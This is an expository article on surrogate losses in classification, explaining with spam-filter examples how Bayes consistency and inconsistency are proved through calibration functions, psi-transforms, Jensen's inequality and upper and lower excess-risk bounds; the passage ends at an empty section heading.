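# Bayes Inconsistency of Surrogate Losses: How It Is Proved and Where It Matters

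## True losses, surrogate losses and what consistency means

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a function that a training procedure minimises in place of the true loss, which is the one its designers care about. They use a surrogate because the available optimisation methods often cannot minimise the true loss. The substitution is harmless if driving the surrogate to its minimum also drives the true loss to its minimum. Some surrogates lack this property, and statisticians call them Bayes inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, minimising such a surrogate can still lead to decisions worse than the best available ones.

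Much of the theory goes back to two papers on binary classification: *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) and *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006). Bayes inconsistency also occurs in more elaborate problems. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved it for surrogates that researchers had been using to measure how the disagreement between two models changes when the data change. Binary classification is still the easiest place to learn the definitions, since every quantity fits on one line.

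### The zero-one loss and its replacements

In binary classification, an input $x$, such as the text of an email, comes with a label $Y$ that is either 1 (spam) or −1 (not spam). Most classifiers compute a real-valued score $f(x)$, and a fixed rule, the decoding map, turns the score into a decision. Here the decoding map takes the sign of the score; with many classes, it usually picks the highest-scoring class. The zero-one loss is 1 if the decision differs from the label and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate.

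The product $v = Y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the score has the right sign. As a function of the margin, the zero-one loss is a step, equal to 1 below zero and 0 above it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. For example, if the filter gives a spam message the score −3 and a small change in the parameters moves the score to −2.9, the decision is still wrong and the loss is still 1. Avoiding gradients does not help much, because minimising the error rate on a training set is typically NP-hard, as Zhang notes, and no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

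Surrogates replace the step with a slope. The hinge loss, $\max(1-v, 0)$, belongs to support vector machines. AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss $e^{-v}$, and logistic regression uses $\ln(1+e^{-v})$, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss on which most neural classifiers train. All three are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. If the score is also linear in the parameters, the whole training problem is convex and has no false minima. (Deep networks lose that guarantee but keep the useful slope.)

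### One input with a 60 per cent label

The risk of a scoring function $f$ is its expected loss over the data distribution. The true risk $R(f)$ is here the probability of a wrong decision, and the surrogate risk $R_\varphi(f)$ is the expected value of the surrogate $\varphi(Yf(X))$. The Bayes risk $R^*$ is the lowest true risk that any measurable function can reach, where "measurable" excludes only functions too irregular to average. Excess risk is the risk minus its optimum, which is $R(f) - R^*$ for the true loss and $R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$ for the surrogate.

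Suppose that $P(Y=1 \mid x) = 0.6$ at a single input $x$. For example, many people receive the same message, and 60 per cent of them consider it spam. The conditional risk is the expected loss at this input. A positive score gives the decision "spam" and a conditional true risk of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a negative score. Since 0.4 is the lowest possible risk, the decision "spam" is optimal and has an excess of zero, even though it is wrong for four recipients in ten. The decision "not spam" has an excess of 0.2. In general, the wrong decision has an excess of $|2\eta - 1|$, where $\eta = P(Y=1 \mid x)$.

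For a surrogate the conditional risk depends on the score itself, call it $\alpha$, and not only on its sign:

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.6$, the conditional surrogate risk is $1 - 0.2\alpha$ for scores between −1 and 1, and it increases as $\alpha$ moves away from that interval in either direction. Its minimum is therefore 0.8, at $\alpha = 1$. The remaining rows use the formulas that Zhang lists for the other two losses.

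| Surrogate | Best score at $\eta = 0.6$ | Conditional surrogate risk there | Conditional surrogate risk at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Exponential | 0.203 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Logistic | 0.405 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

The best scores differ by a factor of almost five, but they are all positive, so the decoding map turns each into the right decision. The last column gives the conditional risk at score 0. Because the conditional risks are convex and lowest at a positive score, no negative score has a risk below that figure. A model that keeps the wrong sign at this input therefore has a surrogate excess of at least 0.2 for the hinge loss and about 0.02 for the other two, and cannot bring it to zero.

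Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, calls the popular justification of surrogates as upper bounds on the zero-one loss misleading when it is the sole justification, except in problems where the Bayes risk is zero. The hinge and exponential losses are never below the zero-one loss, and the logistic loss can be rescaled so that the same holds, but lowering an upper bound need not lower the error rate. In the example, the lowest hinge risk at this input is 0.8, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 0.8. The wrong decision has an error rate of 0.6, which satisfies that guarantee.

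### Minimising one input at a time

Real distributions have many inputs, but over all measurable functions this adds less difficulty than one might expect. The surrogate risk is the average of conditional risks,

$$R_\varphi(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\eta(X)}(f(X))\big],$$

and an unrestricted function may take any value at one input whatever its value at another. So pick the best score for each $x$ separately, or a score as close to the best as desired where no best one exists. No function can do better, since none can go below the minimum at any single input. The optimal surrogate risk is thus the average of the optimal conditional risks, and the same argument holds for the true loss. Marchant and colleagues call a class of models with this freedom pointwise optimizable. A linear model does not have it, because changing a weight to improve the score at one input changes the scores at others.

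Excess risks split over inputs in the same way. The true excess risk is the average, over inputs, of a term that is zero where the decision is right and $|2\eta(x)-1|$ where it is wrong. The surrogate excess risk is also an average of non-negative terms, so it can tend to zero only if the probability of inputs with a sizeable term tends to zero. Consistency therefore depends on whether, for a given $\eta$, the score can approach the lowest conditional surrogate risk while keeping the wrong sign.

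### The definition and its negation

A surrogate is Bayes consistent if the following holds for every distribution and every sequence of measurable functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$:

$$R_\varphi(f_i) \to R_\varphi^* \quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_i) \to R^*.$$

Bartlett and colleagues state the condition in this form. Marchant and colleagues use convergence in probability, which allows for the randomness of models trained on random samples. Stating the condition with sequences, rather than simply requiring every minimiser of the surrogate risk to be optimal for the true risk, also covers cases where no minimiser exists. For example, if an input always has the label 1, the exponential loss keeps falling towards zero as the input's score grows, but never reaches it.

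The word "consistent" has a related use for learning methods. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (Fiedler, 2026) calls a learning method consistent if the risk of the model it returns approaches the Bayes risk as the data set grows. Bayes consistency of a surrogate is instead a property of two losses and a decoding map, and its definition involves no algorithm or sample.

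Consistency must hold for every distribution and every sequence of functions, so a surrogate is inconsistent if there is one distribution and one sequence for which the surrogate excess goes to zero but the true excess does not. When Bartlett and colleagues prove that a surrogate fails, they use a distribution that puts all the probability on a single input, so the sequence of functions is just a sequence of scores for that input.

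We can do this with the spam message alone. Bach gives the loss $\max(-v, 0)$, a hinge with its corner at zero instead of one, as an example of a convex surrogate that fails. At $\eta = 0.6$, its conditional risk is $0.4\alpha$ for positive scores and $0.6|\alpha|$ for negative ones, with a minimum of zero at $\alpha = 0$. For the scores −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, the surrogate excess is 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and so on, which tends to zero. But every score is negative, so every decision is "not spam" and the true excess stays at 0.2.

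This loss is flat for all positive margins, and a model can reach zero loss on any data set by giving every input the score 0. A loss can be inconsistent without either defect, as an example from Bartlett and colleagues shows. Their loss is $e^{-2v}$ for $v \le 0$ and $e^{-v}$ for $v > 0$, which is strictly convex, always decreasing and never below the zero-one loss. It fails because its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Starting from score 0, a small step to the positive side lowers the loss at rate 1 on the 60 per cent of labels that are positive and raises it at rate 2 on the other 40 per cent, a net increase of 0.2 per unit. A step to the negative side raises the loss even faster, so the lowest conditional risk is exactly 1, at score 0. The surrogate excess is about 0.095 at a score of −0.1, 0.008 at −0.01 and 0.0008 at −0.001, but the true excess is 0.2 at all three scores.

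Authors differ on which decision the decoding map assigns to a score of exactly zero (Bartlett and colleagues choose −1, Zhang chooses 1), but the choice does not affect either example.

Minimizing an inconsistent surrogate can lead to the wrong decision, but it doesn't have to. With the scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, both of these surrogates also approach their minimum, and every score decodes to the right decision. On many distributions, an inconsistent surrogate may do no harm.

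### Three failures with other causes

A classifier's risk can exceed the Bayes risk for reasons unrelated to the choice of surrogate. The hinge loss, which is consistent, illustrates each of these reasons on the same input.

Too little data is the most familiar cause of a wrong decision. With five labelled copies of the message, there is about a 32 per cent chance that most carry the label −1, which makes −1 the score that minimises the hinge loss on the sample. With 101 copies, the chance is about 2 per cent. Incomplete optimisation is another cause. If training starts from a score of −1 and stops at −0.5, the decision is wrong, but further steps would have corrected it. The model class may also be too small. If there is a second, equally common message that only 10 per cent of recipients consider spam, and every model in the class gives both messages the same score, the best score for the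 hinge loss is −1, which is wrong for the original message. A richer class would contain a function that separates the two.

In all three cases the surrogate excess risk is above zero. At the original message it is 0.4 for the unlucky sample and 0.3 for the interrupted training run. For the model that cannot tell the two messages apart, it averages 0.2 over both. These errors shrink with more data, longer training or a bigger model, and a careful engineer can see at least some of them in the surrogate risk. Inconsistency is the failure that remains after the surrogate excess risk has gone to zero, and none of these three remedies fixes it.

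Authors differ in how they classify the sources of error. Zhang uses "approximation error" both for the error from a function class that is too weak and for a bias built into the estimation method. Bartlett and colleagues separate the surrogate's contribution from that of the function class by working with expectations over the whole population and with all measurable functions.

### Jensen's inequality

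One tool recurs in nearly all proofs on both sides of the question. A proof usually begins at a single input, with a link function that bounds the conditional true excess in terms of the conditional surrogate excess, and then has to say something about averages over all inputs. Jensen's inequality makes the passage. For a convex function $g$ and a random quantity $Z$,

$$g(\mathbb{E}[Z]) \le \mathbb{E}[g(Z)],$$

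and for a concave function, one that bends the other way, the inequality reverses.

Two equally likely inputs are enough to check this. Suppose the surrogate excess is 0 at one input and 0.4 at the other, so the average is 0.2. Squaring is convex, so the square of the average, 0.04, is less than the average of the squares 0 and 0.16, which is 0.08. The square root is concave, so the root of the average, about 0.447, is greater than the average of the roots 0 and 0.632, which is about 0.316.

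The direction of the inequality determines which kind of link function a proof can use. Suppose that at every input the true excess is at most the square root of the surrogate excess. Then the average true excess in the example is at most 0.316, which is below 0.447, the root of the average surrogate excess. The bound extends from single inputs to the whole distribution because the square root is concave. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) builds its general bounds in this way, starting from distributions concentrated on one input, where conditional and expected loss are the same. This step would fail with the square in place of the root, because the average true excess could be as high as 0.08, while the square of the average surrogate excess is 0.04. A lower bound requires a convex function instead. If the true excess at every input is at least some convex function of the surrogate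 excess, then the average true excess is at least that function of the average surrogate excess. Marchant and colleagues use the inequality in this direction to prove that a surrogate fails.

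## How an upper bound proves that a surrogate works

A proof of consistency has to cover every distribution and every sequence of functions, and nobody can check those one at a time. The usual way round the difficulty is to find a single link function $\xi$, with $\xi(0)=0$ and no jump at zero, such that

$$R(f) - R^* \le \xi\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big)$$

for every measurable $f$ and every distribution. When the surrogate excess goes to zero, the right-hand side goes to zero, and the true excess must go with it.

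For binary classification, Zhang proved bounds of this kind in which $\xi$ is a constant times a root of the surrogate excess. Zhang's *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, also from 2004, extended the analysis to many classes, and its appendix gives the construction in a general form. The construction starts at one input, moves to all inputs, and finally takes the average.

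### The smallest surrogate excess of a bad decision

Write $\Delta(s,x)$ for the true excess at input $x$ when the model outputs the score $s$, and $\Delta_\varphi(s,x)$ for the surrogate excess. (With many classes, $s$ is a vector with one score per class.) The calibration function at $x$ is

$$c(\varepsilon, x) = \inf\{\Delta_\varphi(s,x) : \Delta(s,x) \ge \varepsilon\},$$

the smallest surrogate excess among the outputs whose true excess is at least $\varepsilon$.

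For the message that 60 per cent of recipients consider spam, the wrong decision has a true excess of 0.2. Under the logistic loss, a negative score can bring the surrogate excess arbitrarily close to 0.0201 but not below it, so $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is 0.0201 for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.2. No output has a true excess above 0.2, so for larger $\varepsilon$ the infimum is over an empty set and $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is infinite by convention. For the loss $\max(-v,0)$, which fails on this message, $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero up to 0.2.

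The next step is to take the infimum over inputs, $\bar c(\varepsilon) = \inf_x c(\varepsilon,x)$. Since the bound has to hold on every distribution, the infimum has to allow for every possible probability $\eta$ of the label 1. For the logistic loss it stays positive, because an input counts towards $\bar c(\varepsilon)$ only if a wrong decision on it has a true excess of at least $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are the inputs with $\eta$ at least 0.55 or at most 0.45, and the smallest logistic excess of a wrong decision among them is about 0.005. If 51 per cent of recipients consider a message spam, the wrong sign can have a logistic excess as small as 0.0002, and a more even split makes it smaller still. But the true excess of that wrong decision is only 0.02, so the message does not count towards $\bar c(0.1)$.

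### Passing to the average

At every input, the surrogate excess is now at least $\bar c$ applied to the true excess. The same inequality need not hold for the averages.

Bartlett and colleagues constructed a loss that illustrates the problem. It equals 4 for margins of zero or less, except at −1, where it equals 3, and it equals 0 for positive margins, except at 1, where it equals 2. If the wrong decision at an input has a true excess of $\theta$, its smallest possible surrogate excess is the lesser of $4\theta$ and $(5\theta+1)/2$. Consider two equally likely inputs, one that always has the label 1 and one whose label is a fair coin toss, and give them the scores −1 and −2. The true excesses are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and the surrogate excesses are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The formula gives 1.75 at $\theta = 0.5$, which is more than 1.5, so it is not a valid lower bound on the average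 surrogate excess.

The remedy is to replace $\bar c$ by its convex lower envelope $\zeta$, the largest convex function that is nowhere above it. (Some authors write it as the Fenchel biconjugate, an equivalent description here.) In the example the envelope is the straight line $3\theta$, whose value at 0.5 is exactly 1.5. With $\zeta$ in hand, the rest of the proof fits on one line:

$$\zeta\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta(\Delta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\bar c(\Delta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_\varphi\big] = R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*,$$

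where $\Delta$ and $\Delta_\varphi$ stand for the two excesses of the score $f(X)$ at the input $X$. Jensen's inequality gives the leftmost step, because $\zeta$ is convex. The next holds because $\zeta$ is nowhere above $\bar c$. For the last inequality, note that $f(x)$ is itself one of the outputs with a true excess of at least $\Delta(f(x),x)$, so the infimum over all such outputs cannot exceed its surrogate excess.

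The last step is to solve for the true excess by inverting $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is zero at zero and positive everywhere else, convexity makes it strictly increasing, so it has an inverse. This inverse is the link function $\xi$, which is concave because $\zeta$ is increasing and convex.

This last step needs $\zeta$ to be positive, but so far we can only hope to check that $\bar c$ is. The method therefore requires a bounded true loss. If no true excess exceeds $B$, then for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to $B$, $\bar c$ is at least $\bar c(\varepsilon/2)$ everywhere from $\varepsilon/2$ to $B$, because it never decreases. The straight line from height zero at $\varepsilon/2$ to height $\bar c(\varepsilon/2)$ at $B$ is nowhere above $\bar c$ and is positive at $\varepsilon$, so the envelope is also positive at $\varepsilon$. The zero-one loss has $B = 1$, so classification always meets the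 condition.

If the true loss is unbounded, this argument can fail and the surrogate can be inconsistent. Suppose that $\bar c(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for all positive $\varepsilon$. The only non-negative convex function that lies below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on the whole half-line is zero. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit interval, and for each $M = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ take a model whose true excess is $M$ on a subinterval of length $1/M$ and zero elsewhere. Its average true excess is 1 for every $M$, but if its surrogate excess is $\sqrt{M}$ on that subinterval and zero elsewhere, its average surrogate excess is $1/\sqrt{M}$, which tends to zero as $M$ grows.

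### The psi-transform

In binary classification, the true excess at an input is either zero or $\theta = |2\eta-1|$, which lets one calculate the envelope explicitly. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest conditional surrogate risk, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest among scores with the wrong sign, counting a score of zero as wrong. Bartlett and colleagues define

$$\tilde\psi(\theta) = H^-\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big) - H\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big)$$

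and call its convex lower envelope $\psi$ the psi-transform of the loss. Their definition fixes the true excess at exactly $\theta$, where the general construction requires at least $\varepsilon$. The two envelopes still coincide, because a convex function with its minimum at zero never decreases to the right of it.

Their main theorem is that $\psi(R(f)-R^*) \le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*$ for any non-negative margin loss, convex or not. They call a loss classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, which means that requiring the wrong sign always raises the lowest attainable surrogate risk. They show that calibration is equivalent to Bayes consistency and to $\psi$ being positive above zero. The upper bound proves that the loss is consistent if $\psi$ is positive above zero. Conversely, if calibration fails at some $\eta$, a distribution on a single input with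 that $\eta$ gives a counterexample to consistency, like the one for $\max(-v,0)$.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative.

To show that the condition is sufficient, suppose $\eta > 1/2$. The conditional risk $C_\eta(\alpha)$ has negative slope $(2\eta-1)\varphi'(0)$ at zero, so it falls below $\varphi(0)$ for small positive scores. Because $C_\eta$ is convex, it lies on or above its tangent line at zero, which exceeds $\varphi(0)$ at every negative score. Hence $H^-(\eta) = \varphi(0) > H(\eta)$. The case $\eta < 1/2$ follows by symmetry.

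Suppose the loss has a kink at zero, with slope $a$ just to the left and a larger slope $b$ just to the right. As the score increases from zero, the conditional risk initially changes at the rate $\eta b - (1-\eta)a$. For $\eta$ close to 1/2, this is close to $(b-a)/2$, which is positive, so the risk rises. It also rises as the score decreases from zero, so by convexity zero is a minimiser, and negative scores can have risk arbitrarily close to the minimum. If there is no kink but the derivative at zero is zero or positive, no positive score has lower risk than zero when $\eta > 1/2$, because the loss lies on or above its tangent line at zero. For example, the conditional risk of the loss $v^2$ is $\alpha^2$ for every $\eta$, so training pushes every score to zero.

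The kink argument also shows for which values of $\eta$ a loss can fail. The loss built from $e^{-2v}$ and $e^{-v}$ has slopes −2 and −1 at zero, so as the score increases from zero, the expected loss changes at the rate $2 - 3\eta$. This rate is nonnegative for $\eta$ up to 2/3, so the loss can fail on messages that between half and two thirds of recipients consider spam. At 70 per cent, the minimiser is positive and the decision is correct. The hinge loss also has a kink, but it is at a margin of one and does not make the loss inconsistent.

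The test applies only to convex losses. The non-convex loss with values 0, 2, 3 and 4 is consistent even though it jumps at zero and so has no derivative there. The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(kv)$, with $k$ positive, is smooth but non-convex, and it is also consistent. Bartlett and colleagues find that its $\psi(\theta) = \theta$.

They also prove that every consistent margin loss, multiplied by some positive constant, is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. If no constant worked, the loss would come arbitrarily close to zero at margins of zero or less. On an input that always has the label 1, wrong scores could then have losses arbitrarily close to the minimum, so the loss would not be consistent. Bach's objection to the upper-bound justification therefore needs a qualification, because being an upper bound, up to scaling, is necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

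### The hinge and logistic losses in numbers

The tangent-line argument gives $H^-(\eta) = \varphi(0)$ for every consistent convex margin loss. The difference $\varphi(0) - H$ is already convex in that case, so no envelope is needed and

$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\Big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\Big).$$

For the hinge loss, $\varphi(0) = 1$ and the lowest conditional risk is $1 - |2\eta - 1|$, so $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. The true excess risk is therefore never larger than the hinge excess risk.

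For the logistic loss, $\varphi(0) = \ln 2$, and the lowest conditional risk is the entropy of the label, $-\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$. Therefore

$$\psi(\theta) = \ln 2 + \frac{1+\theta}{2}\ln\frac{1+\theta}{2} + \frac{1-\theta}{2}\ln\frac{1-\theta}{2}.$$

This expression is hard to invert, but it has a simple lower bound. Both $\psi$ and its first derivative are zero at $\theta = 0$, and the second derivative is $1/(1-\theta^2)$, which is at least 1. Integrating twice gives $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta^2/2$. The true excess is therefore at most the square root of twice the logistic excess.

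Suppose a model's surrogate excess is 0.02. The table gives the largest true excess that each bound allows. It also includes two more losses whose transforms Bartlett and colleagues worked out.

| Surrogate | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest true excess at a surrogate excess of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\theta$ | 0.02 |
| Truncated quadratic, $\max(1-v,0)^2$ | $\theta^2$ | 0.14 |
| Exponential | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 |
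| Logistic | at least $\theta^2/2$ | 0.20 |

Zhang's binary theorem gives the same figures for the hinge and logistic losses. If there are constants $c > 0$ and $s \ge 1$ such that $|\eta - 1/2|^s$ is at most $c^s$ times the surrogate excess of a zero score, then the true excess is at most $2c$ times the $s$-th root of the surrogate excess. The hinge loss satisfies this condition with $s=1$ and $c=1/2$, and the logistic loss satisfies it with $s=2$ and $c=1/\sqrt{2}$.

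The table does not rank the losses, because their units differ and two training runs with different losses will not normally end at the same surrogate excess. For example, dividing the logistic loss by $\ln 2$, so that it bounds the zero-one loss from above, changes its entry from 0.20 to about 0.17. Rescaling does not change the shape of the relation, however. To halve the guaranteed true excess, the hinge excess must be halved, but the logistic excess must be cut to a quarter, because the logistic loss has the square-root relation typical of smooth losses.

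### How tight the bound is

A tighter proof could not remove the factor of ten between the hinge and logistic entries. Bartlett and colleagues show that for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 there is a distribution and a function whose true excess is exactly $\theta$ and whose surrogate excess is as close as desired to $\psi(\theta)$. So no bound that uses only the surrogate excess and holds on every distribution can be sharper. They use distributions on two inputs because a point on the convex envelope may be a mixture of two points on the graph of $\tilde\psi$, as with the scores −1 and −2 above. For a convex loss, one input is enough. For example, the 60 per cent message with a tiny negative score has a true excess of 0.2 and a logistic excess just above 0.0201.

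Some distributions allow a much tighter bound. The general bound for the logistic loss is weak because of inputs with $\eta$ near 1/2, where a wrong decision adds very little to the surrogate risk. Suppose every message has $\eta$ of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A wrong decision then has a true excess $\theta$ of at least 0.8 and a logistic excess of at least $\psi(\theta)$. The ratio $\psi(\theta)/\theta$ increases with $\theta$ and is 0.46 at 0.8, so the true excess risk is at most about 2.2 times the surrogate excess risk. A surrogate excess of 0.02 therefore limits the true excess to 0.043 instead of 0.2. Zhang pointed out that a root bound becomes linear in this way when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Bartlett and colleagues proved a range of intermediate bounds for distributions on which values of $\eta$ near 1/2 are possible but rare.

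Data collectors can sometimes produce such a distribution by combining several noisy answers into one label per example, for instance by majority vote. Cheng and Duchi (2026) analyse training on these combined labels in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. If 101 recipients vote on each copy of the 60 per cent message, the majority vote is "spam" about 98 per cent of the time. A wrong sign then has an excess logistic risk of about 0.59 on the cleaned labels, compared with 0.02 on single labels, while its true excess, measured on individual recipients, is still 0.2. Cheng and Duchi show that under low noise, aggregation can make the bound linear over part of its range.

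### Positive at each input, or positive over all of them

The construction requires $\bar c(\varepsilon)$, an infimum over inputs, to be positive. In 2007 Ingo Steinwart distinguished this uniform condition from a weaker one, which requires only that $c(\varepsilon,x)$ be positive at each input $x$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. An infinite collection of positive numbers can have an infimum of zero, so a surrogate may satisfy the pointwise condition but not the uniform one.

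The gap does not arise for margin losses in binary classification, because there $\tilde\psi$ is continuous, and a continuous function that is positive everywhere on a closed interval has a positive minimum. But the gap can easily arise if the surrogate depends on the input, which Marchant and colleagues allow in their general definition of a loss. Suppose that each message $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, with 0 excluded, and that training multiplies the hinge loss by $x$, perhaps because messages with small $x$ come from unreliable sources. A wrong decision with a true excess of $\varepsilon$ then has a surrogate excess of at least $x\varepsilon$. This is positive for every message, but its infimum over messages is zero.

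For this surrogate, $\bar c$ and its envelope are zero everywhere, so the chain of inequalities reduces to the surrogate excess being nonnegative. No proof could supply a single link function that works for all distributions. If all the probability is on a message with $x = 0.001$ that is always spam, a score just below zero has a true excess of 1 but a surrogate excess of about 0.001, and choosing a smaller $x$ can make the surrogate excess arbitrarily small.

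The weighted hinge loss is nevertheless Bayes consistent, because the definition allows the rate to depend on the distribution. Suppose the messages are uniform on the interval and all of them are spam. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of them has the least surrogate excess when its errors are the messages with $x$ below $t$. That minimum is $t^2/2$, so on this distribution the true excess is at most the square root of twice the surrogate excess.

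The general argument is short. Let $B$ bound the true excess, and fix $\varepsilon$ and a small threshold $\tau$. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of inputs with $c(\varepsilon,x) < \tau$. At any other input, a true excess of $\varepsilon$ or more comes with a surrogate excess of at least $\tau$, so such errors have a total probability of at most the surrogate excess risk divided by $\tau$. Everywhere else the true excess is below $\varepsilon$. Adding up,

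$$R(f) - R^* \le \varepsilon + B\left(p(\tau) + \frac{R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*}{\tau}\right).$$

When the surrogate excess goes to zero, the last term disappears. If $\tau$ then goes to zero, so does $p(\tau)$, because $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is positive at every input. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, the bound can be made as small as we like.

Conversely, if $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero at some input for some positive $\varepsilon$, the surrogate fails on a distribution concentrated at that input. The surrogate is therefore consistent exactly when $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is positive for every input and every positive $\varepsilon$, as Cheng and Duchi state in their version of the result. That version replaces the constant bound $B$ on the true excess with a bound $b(x)$ that may vary with the input, provided its average is finite. This weaker condition still excludes the model whose true excess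 is $M$ on a stretch of length $1/M$.

If Zhang's construction gives $\bar c(\varepsilon) = 0$ for a new surrogate, no single link function works on all distributions. This does not prove inconsistency, because the surrogate may still be consistent on each distribution, at a rate that depends on the distribution. A proof of inconsistency requires either an input $x$ at which $c(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero or a distribution on which the surrogate excess vanishes while the true excess stays away from zero. Marchant and colleagues establish the latter by bounding the true excess from below.

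## How a lower bound proves that a surrogate fails

Suppose that spam is rare in the training data, so the filter's designers double the weight of every message with the label 1. The filter now trains on class-weighted cross-entropy. Take a message that 40 per cent of recipients consider spam, and let $q$ be the probability of spam that the model assigns to it. The conditional surrogate risk is

$$-0.8\ln q - 0.6\ln(1-q),$$

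where 0.8 is twice 0.4. The minimum, about 0.956, is at $q = 0.8/1.4 \approx 0.571$, so the decision is "spam". Since 60 per cent of recipients disagree, the true excess is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

The decision changes only when $q$ falls below one half. At $q = 1/2$ the surrogate risk is $1.4\ln 2$, or about 0.970, which is 0.0143 above the minimum. Any model whose surrogate risk is less than 0.0143 above the minimum therefore makes the wrong decision, regardless of how it was trained.

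Marchant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) give a general method for proving failures of this kind. They develop it in their appendix for an arbitrary pair of losses, then apply it to surrogates for the disagreement between two models. They do not discuss class weights, and they did not do the calculations for the filter.

### The smallest true excess near the minimum

For an input $x$ and a number $\varepsilon \ge 0$, let

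$$\Delta G(\varepsilon, x) = \inf\{\Delta(s,x) : \Delta_\varphi(s,x) \le \varepsilon\},$$

the smallest true excess among the outputs whose surrogate excess is at most $\varepsilon$. Zhang's calibration function has the two excesses the other way round, with a floor under the true excess and an infimum over the surrogate excess. For the 40 per cent message, $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is 0.2 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0143, and zero once $\varepsilon$ is larger.

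Marchant and colleagues assume that a reference model gives each input a single label, but the recipients of a message disagree about its label. Their definition still covers the filter because they let the loss depend on the input, so the conditional risk at $x$ can serve as the loss.

The infimum over inputs is $\Delta G(\varepsilon) = \inf_x \Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$. It is never negative, because no excess is. It never increases with $\varepsilon$, because a larger allowance only admits more outputs, and with an unlimited allowance it is zero, since some output decodes to the best decision. The proof also needs the inequality

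$$\Delta G\big(\Delta_\varphi(s,x)\big) \le \Delta(s,x)$$

for every input and every output. It holds because $s$ is itself one of the outputs with a surrogate excess of at most $\Delta_\varphi(s,x)$, so the infimum cannot exceed its true excess.

Applying $\Delta G$ to the average surrogate excess does not necessarily give a lower bound on the average true excess, as the filter shows. Suppose 40 per cent of recipients consider each message spam, and the model assigns a $q$ just under one half to half of the messages and 0.571 to the rest. The average surrogate excess is about 0.0072, and $\Delta G(0.0072)$ is 0.2. But half the decisions are right, so the average true excess is only 0.1.

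As in the proof of the upper bound, the solution is a convex function $\zeta$ that is nowhere above $\Delta G$. Then

$$\zeta\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\zeta(\Delta_\varphi)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta G(\Delta_\varphi)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\big] = R(f)-R^*,$$

where $\Delta_\varphi$ and $\Delta$ are the two excesses of the output $f(X)$ at the input $X$. The first inequality is Jensen's, applied to the average of the surrogate excess. The second holds because $\zeta$ is nowhere above $\Delta G$, and the third is the inequality for single outputs, averaged over inputs. The proof puts no condition on $f$ or on how anyone found it.

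For the largest possible $\zeta$, Marchant and colleagues take the supremum of all straight lines that do not slope upwards and are nowhere above $\Delta G$. In the filter example, this is a line from 0.2 at zero down to 0 at 0.0143, followed by zero:

$$\zeta(\varepsilon) = 0.2\,\max\big(0,\ 1 - \varepsilon/0.0143\big).$$

At 0.0072 the link equals 0.1, which is the true excess of the model that gets half the messages right, so no larger link would be valid there.

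### Positive and continuous at zero

If $\zeta(0)$ is positive and $\zeta$ is continuous at zero, the surrogate is inconsistent. For any sequence of models whose surrogate excess goes to zero, $\zeta$ of the surrogate excess tends to $\zeta(0)$ by continuity. The true excess is always at least $\zeta$ of the surrogate excess, so it cannot go to zero.

When a model is trained on a random sample, its surrogate and true excesses are random. Marchant and colleagues use two standard limit theorems to reach the same conclusion in this case. An explicit link makes the argument shorter. Whenever the filter's surrogate excess is below 0.007, its true excess is at least 0.1, so if the probability of the first event tends to one, the probability of the second does too.

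The link must be continuous, because otherwise the method would classify some consistent losses as inconsistent. The ordinary logistic loss is an example, on an input that always has the label 1. Like the exponential loss, it has no minimiser there, so no output has zero surrogate excess. $\Delta G(0,x)$ is then an infimum over an empty set, infinite by the usual convention, while $\Delta G(\varepsilon,x)$ is zero for every positive $\varepsilon$. A function equal to 1 at zero and to 0 everywhere else is convex on the half-line and nowhere above $\Delta G$. The inequality for averages is valid with this function as the link, which is positive at zero. But every actual model has a positive surrogate excess, where the link is zero, so the bound is trivial.

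### A jump just after zero

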